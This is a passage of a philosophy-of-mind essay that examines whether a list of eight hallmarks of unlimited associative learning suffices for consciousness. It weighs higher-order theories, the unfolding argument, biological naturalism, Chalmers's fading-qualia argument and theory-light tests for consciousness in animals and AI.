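The burden of proof falls first on Birch and colleagues, because they claim sufficiency. Brown and colleagues complain that the 2020 paper offered no argument for it beyond the expectation that many theorists would agree. The complaint is fair, since theorists might all agree and be wrong. But Brown and colleagues also claim that the hallmarks are unlikely to be jointly sufficient, and this needs support too. Apart from the charge that the items are unrelated, their main reason is that the list omits higher-order awareness. The item-by-item argument therefore adds little for anyone who does not already accept a higher-order theory.

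### Which state determines what the experience is like?

Birch and colleagues respond by challenging higher-order theory itself, specifically the version on which a mental state becomes conscious when the person has an actual thought about being in it. Suppose someone looks at a blue sky and their visual system represents blue, but their higher-order thought is that they are seeing a red sky. Is the experience blue or red?

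If the experience is blue, the content of the thought makes no difference to it, and it is unclear why the thought is needed. If the experience is red, the thought determines what it is like, so the thought must contain all the detail found in experience. Birch and colleagues think a thought can't hold that much detail, and they quote Block's remark that people consciously see a million colours but have concepts of only a tiny fraction of them.

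Rosenthal answers that the experience is red. Weisberg and Rosenthal argue that our concepts are richer than the objection implies, because a thought can use comparative concepts such as "lighter than" and "darker than" to represent a vast range of colours. A person needs no name for a shade to think of it as slightly darker than the one beside it. They also point out that people overestimate how much detail they see at once, especially away from the centre of vision. The appeal to comparison works well for two paint samples side by side. It is less convincing for a single shade that fills the whole view, because the thought would have to compare it with shades the person is not seeing.

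In a harder case, someone has the thought that they are seeing red but has no visual state at all. On Rosenthal's view, this person has an experience just like that of seeing red. Critics find this absurd because the supposedly conscious state, seeing red, does not exist. Weisberg and Rosenthal compare the case to Macbeth, who is in a sense aware of a dagger although there is no dagger. They say that what matters is how a person's mental life appears to that person.

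Rosenthal (2026) adds that higher-order theory doesn't predict that such cases ever occur, and that theorists could stipulate that they don't. But Rosenthal thinks that awareness sometimes misrepresents a person's mental states, and cites change blindness as evidence. In these experiments, a feature of an object changes without the viewer consciously noticing, and the viewer may still seem to see the old feature even though the visual system has registered the new one. The result fits higher-order theory well, but a first-order theorist could suggest that a visual representation of the old feature persists alongside the new one and determines the experience.

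Brown (2025), in *Consciousness as representing one's mind*, defends a different version of the higher-order approach, in which the higher-order state is itself the experience, even when the person is unaware of being in it. This makes the case with no visual state less puzzling, because the conscious state does exist. Weisberg and Rosenthal object that pain itself would never be conscious on this view, because there would be something it is like to represent oneself as being in pain but nothing it is like to be in pain. They allow that the disagreement may be about words.

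In *The Emperor's New Phenomenology* (2019), Lau and Brown look for real cases in which people experience more than their first-order perception can account for. In a rare form of Charles Bonnet syndrome, people with damage to the primary visual cortex have vivid hallucinations of faces and objects. They are otherwise cognitively intact and can describe what they see. If conscious vision required signals to return to the primary visual cortex, as some versions of recurrent processing theory hold, these people should not have these hallucinations. But other visual areas survive the damage, and Lau and Brown accept that a first-order theorist could say the relevant perception occurs there.

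Their other main case comes from experiments by Dobromir Rahnev, Brian Maniscalco and colleagues. The researchers showed people striped patterns in attended and unattended places, with stronger contrast in the unattended ones so that people performed equally well in both. People still reported seeing a pattern more often in the unattended places, whether or not one was there.

Signal detection theory, a standard model of perceptual decisions, offers an explanation. It measures sensitivity by d′, the difference between the average responses with and without a pattern, divided by the variability of the responses. A person reports a pattern when the response exceeds some criterion. Suppose that d′ is 1 in both places and that the person uses the same criterion, 1.5, for both. The following figures are only an illustration:

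| | Variability | Average response without a pattern | Average response with a pattern | Correct "yes" | False "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attended | 1 | 0 | 1 | 31% | 7% |
| Unattended | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 50% | 16% |

The person tells pattern from no pattern equally well in both places but says "yes" far more often in the unattended one. Lau and Brown count setting the criterion for "yes" as higher-order, because the brain can set it well only by representing how variable its own signals are. They also think the extra "yes" reports reflect a real difference in experience, because people gave higher visibility ratings in a related task, and the effect persisted when researchers told them after each trial whether they had been right. This evidence makes a deliberate reporting strategy unlikely, but it doesn't rule out an automatic bias in judgement that leaves experience unchanged.

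### Perceptual reality monitoring

A higher-order theorist can also accept that the experience of the sky is blue, provided that the higher-order state has some function other than describing it. The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau's theory of perceptual reality monitoring avoids the dilemma in this way.

Michel explains in *The perceptual reality monitoring theory* that neurons that represent a face can fire because a face is present, but also because of random noise, a memory or an expectation. A brain that treated all this activity alike would constantly form false beliefs. According to the theory, a mechanism called the discriminator judges whether a signal reflects the world at that moment. It uses cues such as how far the signal rises above the usual noise and whether it changes with the person's intentions.

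The discriminator produces something like a pointer in computing, rather than a copy of the signal. A pointer gives the address where information is stored, so the discriminator's output might amount to "the signal at address 101 reflects the world right now". Other systems can use that address to find the representation of a blue sky. A perception is conscious if and only if the discriminator passes such a pointer to the system that forms beliefs. The higher-order state therefore determines whether there is an experience, while the visual state supplies the colour. No thought has to be as detailed as the experience, and the two states can't conflict about the colour because only the visual state represents it.

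The theory could also explain blindsight. Damage to the primary visual cortex reduces both the signals and the background noise. If the discriminator is still set for the old level of noise, it will reject genuine signals as too weak to be reliable, even though they remain strong enough to guide guesses. Michel also cites experiments in which an image moves with the eye and so stays on the same part of the retina. Such images usually fade from view. Real objects rarely follow eye movements, so the discriminator should reject such signals. The findings fit the theory, but they don't show that the same mechanism is responsible for experience in general.

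Birch and colleagues think Lau's theory still has to account for emotions, imagination, conscious memories and afterimages, which people can experience without taking them to be perceptions of the world. They also doubt that the theory is a higher-order one, since on their reading the tag doesn't represent the first-order state. Michel says it does, because the pointer refers to that state.

Weisberg and Rosenthal also question, from the opposite side, whether a tag is enough to make someone aware of being in a state. Lau and Brown acknowledge a similar problem with a related view, on which the two states jointly determine the experience. A thought that one is in pain would at least explain why one seems to be in pain, but it is unclear why merely referring to a state should make it conscious.

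### Adding a ninth item

Adding an item to a list can't make the list less likely to be sufficient, so Birch and colleagues could add a higher-order item. They would consider it unnecessary, while higher-order theorists would say the same of much of the original list, since they think suitable awareness of a state is what makes it conscious. But both groups could accept that an organism with all nine items has experiences.

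Anyone who adds awareness of one's own states to the list would have to word the item carefully. "Is aware of its own experiences" would make the list sufficient by definition. Even requiring that the awareness seem direct is risky, because it refers to how things seem to the subject. A better item would be the capacity to represent oneself as being in a mental state without relying on observation or conscious inference. This describes something an organism can do and leaves open whether doing it involves experience.

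A less demanding item would require only that the organism mark some of its perceptual signals as reliable. The existing list may already imply this. In a 2022 talk, *Theories of consciousness*, Birch discussed Nicholas Shea and Chris Frith's argument that a workspace needs some form of metacognition, or monitoring of one's own cognition, to be effective. This is plausible, because an animal that combines a clear sight with a faint smell will do better if it gives the clearer signal more weight. If Shea and Frith are right, the ninth item would exclude few animals or none, and UAL could remain a marker for the whole list.

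Rosenthal would not be satisfied, however, because he holds that higher-order awareness is "plainly different from metacognition". People can be aware of a thought without assessing it. They can also monitor their thinking unconsciously, as when someone gives up on a problem and the answer comes to mind later. Rosenthal infers that something must have been checking the intermediate steps, although the person was unaware of them.

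The more demanding item would raise the same problem for UAL as Rudrauf and Williford's geometrical processing, since an animal might learn about compound stimuli without representing its own mental states. Requiring such representation need not exclude most animals. Berger and Mylopoulos (2024), in *HOTT and heavy*, argue that many animals have the higher-order thoughts that consciousness requires. They don't base this argument on evidence of animal metacognition, because an animal might assess the accuracy of its own states without any concept of a mental state.

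Testing for awareness of one's own states would also be difficult. Rosenthal (2025) argues that researchers can infer from behaviour what an animal's states represent but not whether those states are conscious, so they need a theory based on the human case. Rosenthal proposes using that theory in experiments on animals' detection of changes. Brown and colleagues think it is premature to look for transition markers until researchers can reliably distinguish conscious from unconscious states in people.

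The demanding version of the item would persuade more higher-order theorists, but there is no agreed way to test for it in a bee or a trout. The undemanding version is easier to test for, but simple machines can also track how reliable their own signals are, so on its own it would do little to convince anyone who doubts that the original eight items are enough.

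## The demand for a mechanism: how capacities are connected and what realises them

Some people think that no description of what an organism can do will settle whether it has experiences, so adding a ninth item to the list would not satisfy them. They want to know how the organism does those things. For some of them, an account of how the capacities work together would be enough. Others think experience requires a particular causal structure, such as one in which signals loop back to where they came from, or particular biological processes.

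Block's extreme example of why the mechanism might matter came up in a January 2026 interview on the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast. In the example, a machine converses by looking up replies that programmers have stored for everything a person might type, then for everything the person might type after that, and so on for an hour. If the person types 5,000 characters, chosen from 30 letters and symbols, there are 30^5000 possible inputs, or about 10^7386, so nobody could build the machine. But if it existed, it would converse as well as its programmers, and Block thinks it would clearly not be conscious.

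This machine suggests that behaviour alone is not enough for consciousness, and that the inner workings must also meet some condition. It is not a counterexample to the claim about the hallmarks, because it isn't alive, it could not exist in practice, and Birch and colleagues describe the hallmarks partly by brain processes that a table of answers lacks.

### The chemoton

Gánti's hallmarks of life also look like a miscellany. Nothing about having a boundary obviously has to do with storing information. The chemoton, Gánti's abstract model of a minimal living thing, connects them. It consists of three chemical systems, each of which makes more of itself with help from the others:

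- A metabolic cycle takes in nutrients and gives off waste. Each turn produces more of the cycle's own molecules, along with raw materials for the other two systems.
- A template, which is a long chain molecule, copies itself from some of those raw materials. The copying releases a by-product.
- A membrane encloses everything. The by-product of copying combines with another product of the cycle to form new membrane molecules.

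The membrane can't grow unless the template is copying itself, so the membrane and its contents grow in step. When both have doubled, there is enough membrane for two spheres of the original size. A single sphere with that much surface would have 2^1.5, or about 2.8, times the original volume, but the contents have only doubled. The membrane is too large for a single full sphere, so the system tends to pinch into two.

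Gánti did not say which molecules play these parts, so the chemoton is an architecture and not a complete mechanism. But anyone who follows the reactions can work out that the system will keep a boundary, metabolise, grow and reproduce, and can see why these capacities occur together.

### The minimal UAL architecture

Birch and colleagues wanted something similar for consciousness, partly because of the complaint that their hallmarks had almost nothing to do with one another. In their 2021 reply, Birch and colleagues therefore added a diagram of a "minimal UAL architecture", simplified from a model in Ginsburg and Jablonka's book. It has five units:

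- The sensory unit combines information from the senses.
- The motor unit does the same for information about movement.
- The memory unit stores what the animal has learned.
- The reinforcement unit evaluates stimuli and actions.
- The central association unit connects the other four, and resembles a minimal global workspace.

Suppose a young bird pecks a striped caterpillar and finds it bitter. The sensory unit joins the stripes, colour and shape into one object. Signals from the motor unit identify the bird's own peck as the cause of the taste, and the reinforcement unit marks the taste as bad. The association unit combines this information and sends it back out, and the memory unit stores the caterpillar as something not to peck. The next day the bird glimpses a few stripes behind a leaf. Memory supplies the rest of the pattern and its bad value, and the bird leaves the caterpillar alone.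 If the caterpillars later turn out to be harmless, the same connections allow the bird to change the value.

The connections between units must run both ways, because a one-way path from the senses through memory to movement would not let a remembered pattern complete what the bird is seeing now. The authors suggest that the association unit may send predictions to the other units, which return error signals so that the bird's model of the world can improve, but the architecture does not depend on this idea.

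Birch and colleagues spread attention throughout their architecture instead of giving it a separate unit. Each unit amplifies some signals and excludes others, and has several levels of processing and its own local memory and reinforcement. By contrast, an influential diagram of the global workspace, published by Dehaene and colleagues in 1998, includes attentional systems alongside those for perception, memory and evaluation.

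According to Birch and colleagues, anything with this architecture has at least a minimal form of all eight hallmarks. If the hallmarks in their minimal form are sufficient for experience, the architecture is too. But the architecture could be sufficient even if the hallmarks are not, because an organism might have the same eight capacities connected in some other way. Someone who thinks organisation is essential could therefore accept that the architecture is sufficient but deny that the list is.

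Birch and colleagues may be close to this position. In 2020 they wrote that the many mechanisms underlying UAL in living organisms "constitute" biological consciousness and are nomologically sufficient for it. On this view, the capacities show that suitable mechanisms are present. The list can then be sufficient for consciousness without explaining it, much as a fever can be a reliable sign of an infection without causing it.

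### Are boxes and arrows a mechanism?

Robert Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, defended explanations of this kind. To explain a complicated capacity, one breaks it down into simpler ones and shows how they add up to it when exercised in an organised way. An assembly line's capacity to produce a car, for example, breaks down into the tasks performed at each station. This explains how the factory makes cars, even to someone who doesn't know whether people or robots do the welding. By that standard, the UAL architecture already explains UAL, or at least outlines an explanation.

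Piccinini and Craver, who regard functional analyses as sketches of mechanisms, deny that such an explanation can stand by itself. An analysis of the factory is correct only if there are stations that perform the tasks. Likewise, the UAL architecture is correct for bees only if their brains have parts that do what the five units are supposed to do, and anatomy and physiology have to settle that. Birch and colleagues report that vertebrates, cephalopods and arthropods with UAL have identifiable brain regions for combining information, storing compound patterns, assigning value, running motor programmes and associating sensation with movement.

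A sketch also needs some limit on what counts as a part. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth discusses the philosopher Derek Shiller's warning that if we may divide things into parts however we like, the water in a bucket might briefly match the functional organisation of a brain. Shiller proposes, among other constraints, that parts must play their roles because of their own causal powers. The UAL architecture presumably needs a rule like this, and Piccinini and Craver's view supports one, because arbitrarily chosen regions of water are not working parts of anything.

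But suppose that biologists worked out the honey bee's entire mechanism for learning, down to the individual synapse. A critic could still ask why there is anything it is like to be a bee. The chemoton is different, because once we understand how it maintains itself, grows and divides, little remains to be explained about whether it is alive. The demand for a mechanism therefore combines two requests. One is for a mechanism that explains the capacities, which biologists can hope to find. The other is for a mechanism that makes experience intelligible, which is much harder to provide, and no current theory is widely accepted as providing one.

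### Loops and unfolded networks

The two-way connections in the UAL architecture raise the more specific question of whether experience requires the loops themselves or only what they enable an animal to do. In *The Unfolding Argument*, Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) argue that no scientific theory can include the claim that experience requires the loops themselves.

Their argument depends on the difference between recurrent and feedforward networks. In a recurrent network, signals can return to units they have already passed through, while in a feedforward network they only move onwards. A feedforward network can still use its own past if it has enough units.

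Take a device that reports whether it has seen an odd number of flashes. A single looped unit can do this by keeping a state s, which is 1 for odd and 0 for even. At each moment it adds the new input x (1 for a flash, 0 for none) to its previous state, counting 1 + 1 as 0:

s(now) = s(before) + x(now)

If the inputs are 1, 0, 1, its states are 1, 1, 0, so it reports an even number of 1s. To unfold the loop, an engineer builds one unit for each moment, so a thousand moments would need a thousand units. For these three inputs, the first unit handles the first input and passes its result to the second, which adds the second input and passes the result to the third. The third unit also arrives at 0. No signal returns to an earlier unit, but the chain gives the same answer as the loop for any three inputs.

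Feedforward and recurrent networks can both approximate any input-output behaviour as closely as one likes, though the feedforward version often needs far more neurons. Researchers have built such pairs for practical purposes. One team reached superhuman scores on Atari video games with a feedforward network, and another later matched those scores with a recurrent one.

Integrated information theory assigns each system a number, ϕ (phi), which measures how far its parts form an integrated whole through their effects on one another. Doerig and colleagues explain that ϕ is always zero in a feedforward network and always above zero in a recurrent one, so the theory implies that feedforward networks are never conscious and recurrent networks always are. Lamme's recurrent processing theory implies the same, since it identifies experience with recurrent processing.

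The authors count this against both theories, on the basis of four premises:

- Scientists study consciousness through physical measurements that rely on people's reports, such as button presses.
- For any recurrent system there is a feedforward system with the same inputs and outputs, and vice versa.
- No experiment can distinguish two such systems unless it measures their internal workings.
- Researchers cannot treat a measurement of brain activity as a sign of consciousness in advance, because they are trying to find out how brain activity and consciousness are related.

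A theory of this kind is therefore false if an unfolded network can be conscious. If its proponents deny that such a network can be conscious, no experiment could support the denial, so Doerig and colleagues conclude that the theory is outside science.

They illustrate the problem with a feedforward implant that replaces the part of a person's brain that processes sound. The implant receives and sends the same patterns of nerve impulses as the original tissue, so the rest of the brain carries on as before. The person still says that the rain sounds like music, but according to a theory that says consciousness requires feedback loops, the person may no longer hear anything.

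ϕ can also go up without any change in behaviour. Suppose a network first applies a function f to its input and then a function h, giving h(f(x)). An engineer could insert a highly integrated device that computes some reversible function g, followed by a feedforward network that undoes it:

h(g⁻¹(g(f(x)))) = h(f(x))

The output is unchanged, but the system now has the ϕ of the inserted device, which can be as high as the engineer wants. By the same method, a system could report seeing a cat when, according to the theory, it is smelling ham.

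Defenders of integrated information theory accept the mathematics. They have long said that an unconscious feedforward system could do whatever a conscious recurrent one does, and they take this as a reason to begin with experience rather than function. Doerig and colleagues call this circular, because only someone who already believed the theory would have reason to think one system conscious and the other not.

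The last premise is probably the most disputable. Researchers can measure both reports and brain activity in people. If they found that people stopped reporting a stimulus whenever the loops failed, they might reasonably infer that loops matter, and apply that conclusion to systems whose reports they had some reason to distrust. Doerig and colleagues answer that an unfolded system would give the same reports without the loops, so the correlation in humans does not show that loops are what matters. But Block's lookup table creates the same problem for the theories they prefer. The table could give the same reports as a person with a global workspace, so a workspace theorist who calls only the person conscious is also relying on a difference that no input-output experiment could reveal. The argument seems to threaten every theory that makes consciousness depend on internal processes.

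Doerig and colleagues think the unfolding argument doesn't apply to workspace theories, because those theories require broadcast, which a network can still perform after unfolding. They describe a feedforward workspace that holds information by copying it from each layer to the next, where other processes can consult it at any stage. They add that the argument would apply to a workspace theory that required recurrence for its own sake. Birch and colleagues face the same choice about their two-way arrows. If the loops themselves matter, the architecture is sufficient partly because of its causal structure, but if only broadcast matters, an unfolded version should also be sufficient.

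Birch and colleagues can avoid choosing as long as they discuss only animals. They accept that a feedforward system could in theory have UAL, but see no reason to think that one could realistically have evolved. Doerig and colleagues point out that a brain has to fit inside a skull and run on limited energy, and that loops usually save neurons. So every animal with the eight hallmarks probably has loops too. The list could then be sufficient for experience in animals even if experience depends on loops, which the list never mentions. Integrated information theorists might accept the list for the same reason.

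### Does it matter what a mind is made of?

Functionalists hold that a mind depends on how a system is organised, not on what it is made of. Godfrey-Smith (2023), who opposes much of this view, describes it as allowing any material that can take on the right organisation, so a computer without proteins or DNA could have a human mind. Block and Seth both doubt that this is true of experience, for different reasons.

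Block distinguishes a role, the abstract pattern of causes and effects, from its realiser, which is whatever carries out that pattern. For some processes, performing the right computation is enough for the process to occur, and Block thinks reasoning may be one of these. Freezing is different, because a computer can work through the steps by which water turns to ice without any water freezing. Block thinks nobody knows whether experience is more like reasoning or freezing. If it is like freezing, a machine could have attention, memory and the other capacities on the list without having experiences.

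Block told Carroll that mechanisms matter but the material they are made of does not, so neurons using different ions might work equally well. One candidate mechanism, which Block offers only as speculation, is the alternation between electrical and chemical signals in our nervous system. Block points to comb jellies, gelatinous sea animals that have a largely electrical nervous system during at least one stage of life, and notes that this design did not lead to more complex animals. This is thin evidence for a link with experience, since complexity and experience are different things. Asked for a probability, Block gives 50% to each side.

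In *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), the blogger SelfAwarePatterns thinks Block has not found the mechanism his argument needs. Block considers chemical signalling as a way for neurons to inhibit one another, but admits that some electrical connections do this too. The blogger adds that any realiser also has a causal role at a lower level, so the dispute may be about how detailed a description of the organisation must be. This seems right for many of the proposed realisers. Chemical signalling, for example, is itself an organised process, and in principle something else could play each part in it.

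Seth defends biological naturalism, the view that only living systems are conscious, though not necessarily all of them. The view does not require carbon, so life with a different chemistry might qualify. Seth argues partly that brains have no clean division between software and hardware. Neurons use nitric oxide, a gas that diffuses freely through cell membranes, so an artificial neuron would have to detect it at an unmanageable number of places. Some neurons also seem to fire partly to protect themselves from a build-up of damaging chemicals. If so, the firing that carries information also helps keep the cell alive.

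Engineers have seen something like this in evolved designs. In work that Seth cites, Adrian Thompson used a computer version of natural selection to configure programmable chips. Some of the resulting designs worked only because of where their components lay in relation to the power supply, and others depended on the temperature of the room, though nobody had planned either dependence. Evolution uses whatever physical properties are available, so the role and the realiser may be hard to separate in anything that evolved.

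Seth also has a positive argument, based on his favoured view that perception is the brain's best guess about the causes of its sensory signals. Some of these guesses are about the state of the body, and their main purpose is to keep the body within the limits it needs to survive, which could explain why emotions feel good or bad. Seth traces this need for regulation down to single cells, which constantly rebuild themselves, and suggests that experience may be tied to this self-maintenance. The evaluative system on the list of hallmarks fits this idea well. Things can be good or bad for a bird because it can die, but it is less clear in what sense anything is good or bad for a program that maximises a number.

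The step from bodily regulation to a requirement of life is the weak point. It relies on the free energy principle, a general account of how living things persist by keeping their sensory signals predictable, and Seth acknowledges that the principle's larger claims remain much debated. Kleiner objects, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. Schwitzgebel, in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, complains that biological naturalists often leave it unclear which property of animals computers lack, or why it matters. Both critics are in effect demanding a mechanism from biological naturalists. Those who reject a list because it names no mechanism ought to be able to name one themselves, but so far they have only proposed candidates.

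### Why the claim is limited to living organisms

Birch and colleagues tried to find signs of consciousness that do not depend on a particular kind of brain, but they limit their claim to living organisms, which makes it "relative to a specific material substrate". They are therefore less opposed to Block and Seth than they might seem.

Machines could cause them trouble in two ways that need different answers. One is that a machine might have UAL but few of the hallmarks. Their answer, as with viruses, is that the machine's UAL would be derived and not original. A computer virus is an even closer parallel. It copies a long string of digits, so it has unlimited heredity, but a human had to write it, so artificial heredity could not have come before biological heredity in any world.

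This reply defends UAL as a marker of when consciousness first evolved, but it doesn't address the case of a robot with a body, a workspace, an evaluative system and all the other hallmarks. The robot's origin seems irrelevant to whether those hallmarks are enough for experience. The claim covers only living organisms, so it excludes the robot, and the authors leave open whether the robot would be conscious.

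Birch and colleagues say only that living things with the hallmarks are conscious, and this limit is weaker than biological naturalism. In *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness*, Saad formulates a "biological requirement" that, at least in our world, nothing has experiences without having biological states. This necessary condition would rule out conscious machines that had no such states. Someone can accept Birch and colleagues' claim whether or not they accept Saad's requirement.

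Still, the limit needs a reason. It might be caution, since every uncontroversial case of consciousness is a living animal and generalising further is risky. Or life might contribute something to consciousness. If so, the eight capacities suffice only together with some feature of living things that the list does not identify, and the claim contains an unspecified mechanism.

The claim could be true either way. In 1960, any car on sale that could do 150 kilometres an hour burned petrol or diesel, and anyone could apply that rule without inspecting the engine. The rule held because of the engines then available, not because speed requires combustion, and it stopped holding when manufacturers began to sell fast electric cars. "Any living organism with the eight hallmarks is conscious" might be a similar rule, one that works for fish and octopuses but wouldn't show whether a robot is conscious.

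For animals, the limit to living organisms answers part of Block's and Seth's concern. Every animal that Birch and colleagues credit with UAL has living cells, a metabolism and neurons that communicate chemically, so if experience needs one of these, they all have it. But experience might need something less widespread, such as a type of circuit found only in vertebrates. An octopus could then be alive, have all the hallmarks and feel nothing. The limit helps only if every living organism with the listed capacities also has whatever experience requires, and nobody can check that without some idea of what the requirement is.

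The boundary is not sharp either. The biologist Michael Levin, in one of the nine commentaries, raised the case of hybrids that combine cells with artificial materials. Birch and colleagues treat UAL in these hybrids as derived and say it is an open question what such a system would need for UAL, including whether it would need something like a central nervous system. They hope that research on hybrids will show how UAL depends on its material. It might also show how much the original claim depended on the word "living", since engineers could replace some of the biology while keeping the capacities.

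### Replacing neurons one at a time

The philosopher David Chalmers's fading-qualia argument is a well-known reason to think that material makes no difference to consciousness. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks. In the thought experiment, surgeons replace a person's neurons one by one with silicon parts until the whole brain is silicon. Each part responds to every possible input exactly as the neuron did, so the person's behaviour never changes.

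If the silicon brain has no experience, experience must have disappeared at some point during the replacement. It could have vanished all at once, but then replacing a single neuron would have made the difference between a full mental life and none. If it faded gradually instead, then halfway through the person would have had only a dim experience of red while sincerely insisting that it was as vivid as ever. Chalmers finds it implausible that someone otherwise fully rational could be so wrong about their own experience. The most plausible alternative is that the experience never changed, in which case silicon can support it.

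Block objects that this begs the question. If experience does depend on biology, the replacements would change it, and the person need not notice. Seth adds that a person's experience can change without the person experiencing the change. The objection shows that fading is possible, but anyone who accepts fading must allow that people's reports, which researchers need to study experience at all, could become completely unreliable without any change in functional organisation.

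Other critics deny that the silicon parts could exist. Godfrey-Smith argues that replacing living parts with non-living ones would inevitably change how the brain works and how the person behaves, because metabolism, electric fields and fine details of timing influence neural activity. Rosa Cao, who gave the example of nitric oxide, makes a similar argument. If they are right, we can't infer from the experiment what would happen to experience under the actual laws of nature, because the experiment could never take place. Chalmers's conclusion might still be true, but only of systems that nobody could build from silicon.

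Even if the argument succeeds, it offers little support for the claim that a short list of capacities is sufficient for consciousness, because it shows at most that a system with the same *fine-grained* organisation as a conscious person is conscious. Every silicon part has to do what one particular neuron did. A honey bee has about a million neurons and a human about 86 billion, so they cannot be matched one to one. The bee may have attention, memory, evaluation and the other capacities on the list, but it is far from being a functional duplicate of a person.

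We also can't get from the person to the bee by a series of small steps. Suppose surgeons replaced whole regions of a human brain with simpler devices that preserved only the eight capacities. The person would gradually lose language, plans and much of their knowledge, and their reports would change or stop. Their experience could fade without their being mistaken about it, because they would no longer claim that everything was as vivid as before. Chalmers's argument relies on the absurdity of such a mistake, so it would not rule out fading in this case.

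The argument can support the claim that a close copy of a conscious system is also conscious, but it cannot show that the original is conscious. If octopuses are conscious, it gives a functionalist a reason to think that an exact silicon duplicate of an octopus would be too, and that such a duplicate would not need to be a living organism to be conscious.

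## Lists as evidence of consciousness instead of sufficient conditions

A list of capacities could be evidence of consciousness without being sufficient for it, just as a fever and a rash give a doctor good reason to suspect measles but don't guarantee that a child has it. An octopus with attention, memory and flexible values might be more likely to have experiences than an animal without them, even if nobody can show that these capacities guarantee experience.

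In *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, Birch (2020) defends this cautious use of a list. Birch compares cognitive abilities to symptoms, so having more of them strengthens the case that an animal is conscious. Birch does not claim that any number of them is nomologically sufficient for consciousness.

### How much theory to assume

Birch reaches this position by criticizing two others. One is the theory-heavy approach, which applies a theory of human consciousness to animals. Global workspace theory, for example, has good human evidence, because people can report which stimuli they experience. But that evidence shows at most that a complete human workspace is sufficient for consciousness, and no other animal has one, since ours also serves speech and explicit reasoning. The evidence doesn't show how much of the workspace an animal could lack and still be conscious.

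Merker's theory, which locates the basis of consciousness in the midbrain, is less demanding, and Barron and Klein argue that insects have an equivalent structure. But the human evidence for it is weaker. Much of it comes from children born with severe damage to the cortex, who turn towards objects and seem to recognise their families but cannot report any experience. These children also have varying amounts of cortex left. More animals can meet a less demanding condition, but the human evidence that the condition is sufficient is weaker. Birch calls this trade-off the dilemma of demandingness, and it also applies to the eight hallmarks.

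A theory-neutral approach starts from similarities in behaviour. The philosopher Michael Tye proposes that if pain causes a certain behaviour in people, we may infer that it causes the same behaviour in an animal, unless we have some reason to think otherwise. We need the exception because very simple systems can learn to avoid harmful stimuli, including a nematode with 302 neurons and even a rat's spinal cord disconnected from the brain. But we can't decide whether the lack of a cortex is a reason to think otherwise without some view of what consciousness requires, so the approach still depends on theory.

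### Abilities that consciousness makes easier

Birch's own approach is theory-light. It assumes only that, other things being equal, perceiving something consciously helps with a cluster of cognitive abilities concerning that thing, compared with perceiving it unconsciously. This is the facilitation hypothesis, and workspace theorists, higher-order theorists and even integrated information theorists can accept it. But it rules out the views that conscious perception makes no difference to cognition and that it helps only with accurate report.

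Candidates for the cluster include trace conditioning, rapid reversal learning (adjusting quickly when a cue starts to predict the opposite of what it did before) and learning that links one sense with another. A sceptic could accept that bees have all these abilities but say that they use them without conscious experience. Birch therefore wants researchers to look for conditions that switch the abilities off.

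Suppose an experimenter shows a bee a pattern and immediately follows it with a second pattern, as in experiments on subliminal perception in people. The bee can't say whether it saw the first pattern. But suppose it can no longer connect that pattern with a later reward, adjust to reversals or link the pattern with a smell, while it can still learn simpler associations. If the same abilities fail together in people who perceive a stimulus unconsciously, the bee's result supports both the conclusion that the second pattern masked the first and the conclusion that these abilities depend on conscious perception.

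In 2020 the evidence fell well short of this. Bees quickly learn reversed associations, and bumblebees that had found sugar at a cross-shaped pattern of scent later preferred cross-shaped pictures. But Birch knew of no evidence on whether masking affects these abilities in bees, so he took no side on whether bees are conscious.

Even a successful masking experiment would leave a rival explanation, because Rosenthal's caution about weak signals applies here too. A mask may weaken the signal from the first pattern, and the harder abilities may just need a stronger signal than the easier ones. If so, a bee without conscious experience could produce the predicted result.

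### The thermometer strategy

Bayne, Seth and colleagues, in *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond*, recommend developing tests for consciousness the way people developed thermometers. People first judged temperature by touch, used those judgements to build thermometers, and later trusted thermometers enough to correct the judgements. Bayne and colleagues treat consciousness as a natural kind, meaning a category whose members share an underlying nature. Negro and Mudrik, in *Testing for consciousness beyond consensus cases*, illustrate natural kinds with gold. Anything with atomic number 79 is gold, but people could identify gold by its yellowish colour and malleability long before they knew about atoms. If consciousness is also a natural kind, researchers can look for properties that occur together because of it, without first having a complete theory.

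The procedure goes in steps:

- Researchers run several tests on people who can report their experiences, and check that the tests agree.
- They take those tests to a neighbouring group, such as patients who don't respond after a brain injury, and add new ones where they can.
- They raise or lower their confidence in each test according to how well it agrees with the others, and apply the revision to the original group as well.
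- They use the revised tests on a less familiar group, and so on towards animals and eventually machines.

Tests for consciousness can disagree about the same patient. In one test, an experimenter asks a patient in a brain scanner to imagine playing tennis. In another, the patient hears a story, and researchers look for the brain activity of someone following it. If a patient passes the tennis test but fails the story test, either the pass was a false positive or the story test missed a conscious person. Bayne and colleagues suggest deciding between these explanations by how often each test has made each kind of mistake in similar patients.

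Patients also provide a check on tests for consciousness that animals do not, because some patients recover. Negro and Mudrik report that one test, which measures the complexity of the brain's response to a magnetic pulse, has been very good at predicting who will regain consciousness. Even people who reject the theory behind the test therefore have a reason to trust the test.

It is less clear which group should come next. In ancestry and anatomy, a newborn is closer to an adult human than an octopus is, but an octopus may be closer in what it can do. Bayne and colleagues leave the choice open and hope research will settle it. The choice could affect the result, since confidence in a test depends on which groups researchers have already tried it on.

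Results from such tests are probabilities. Negro and Mudrik warn against reading a probability of 0.6 as a degree of consciousness, because it measures the investigator's uncertainty about whether the system is conscious. They add that passing a test is usually stronger evidence of consciousness than failing is of its absence. For example, a dreaming person who ignores an instruction is still having experiences.

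### Indicators drawn from theories

Artificial systems are much less like us than patients or octopuses are, and their behaviour is a poor guide to whether they are conscious, since engineers can train a program to imitate people while it works in a completely different way. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) therefore look inside the system. Birch is a co-author, but the method is theory-heavy. The researchers identify what each of several scientific theories requires for consciousness, then restate those requirements as computations that can be looked for in a program.

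This produces fourteen indicators. Four come from global workspace theory, including a limited-capacity workspace and the broadcast of its contents to every specialised module. Another four come from higher-order theories, including monitoring that separates reliable perceptions from noise. The rest include a model of the system's own attention, agency, and embodiment, which here means modelling how the system's outputs affect its inputs. Several indicators overlap with the eight hallmarks. Butlin and colleagues also discuss unlimited associative learning but do not include it as an indicator.

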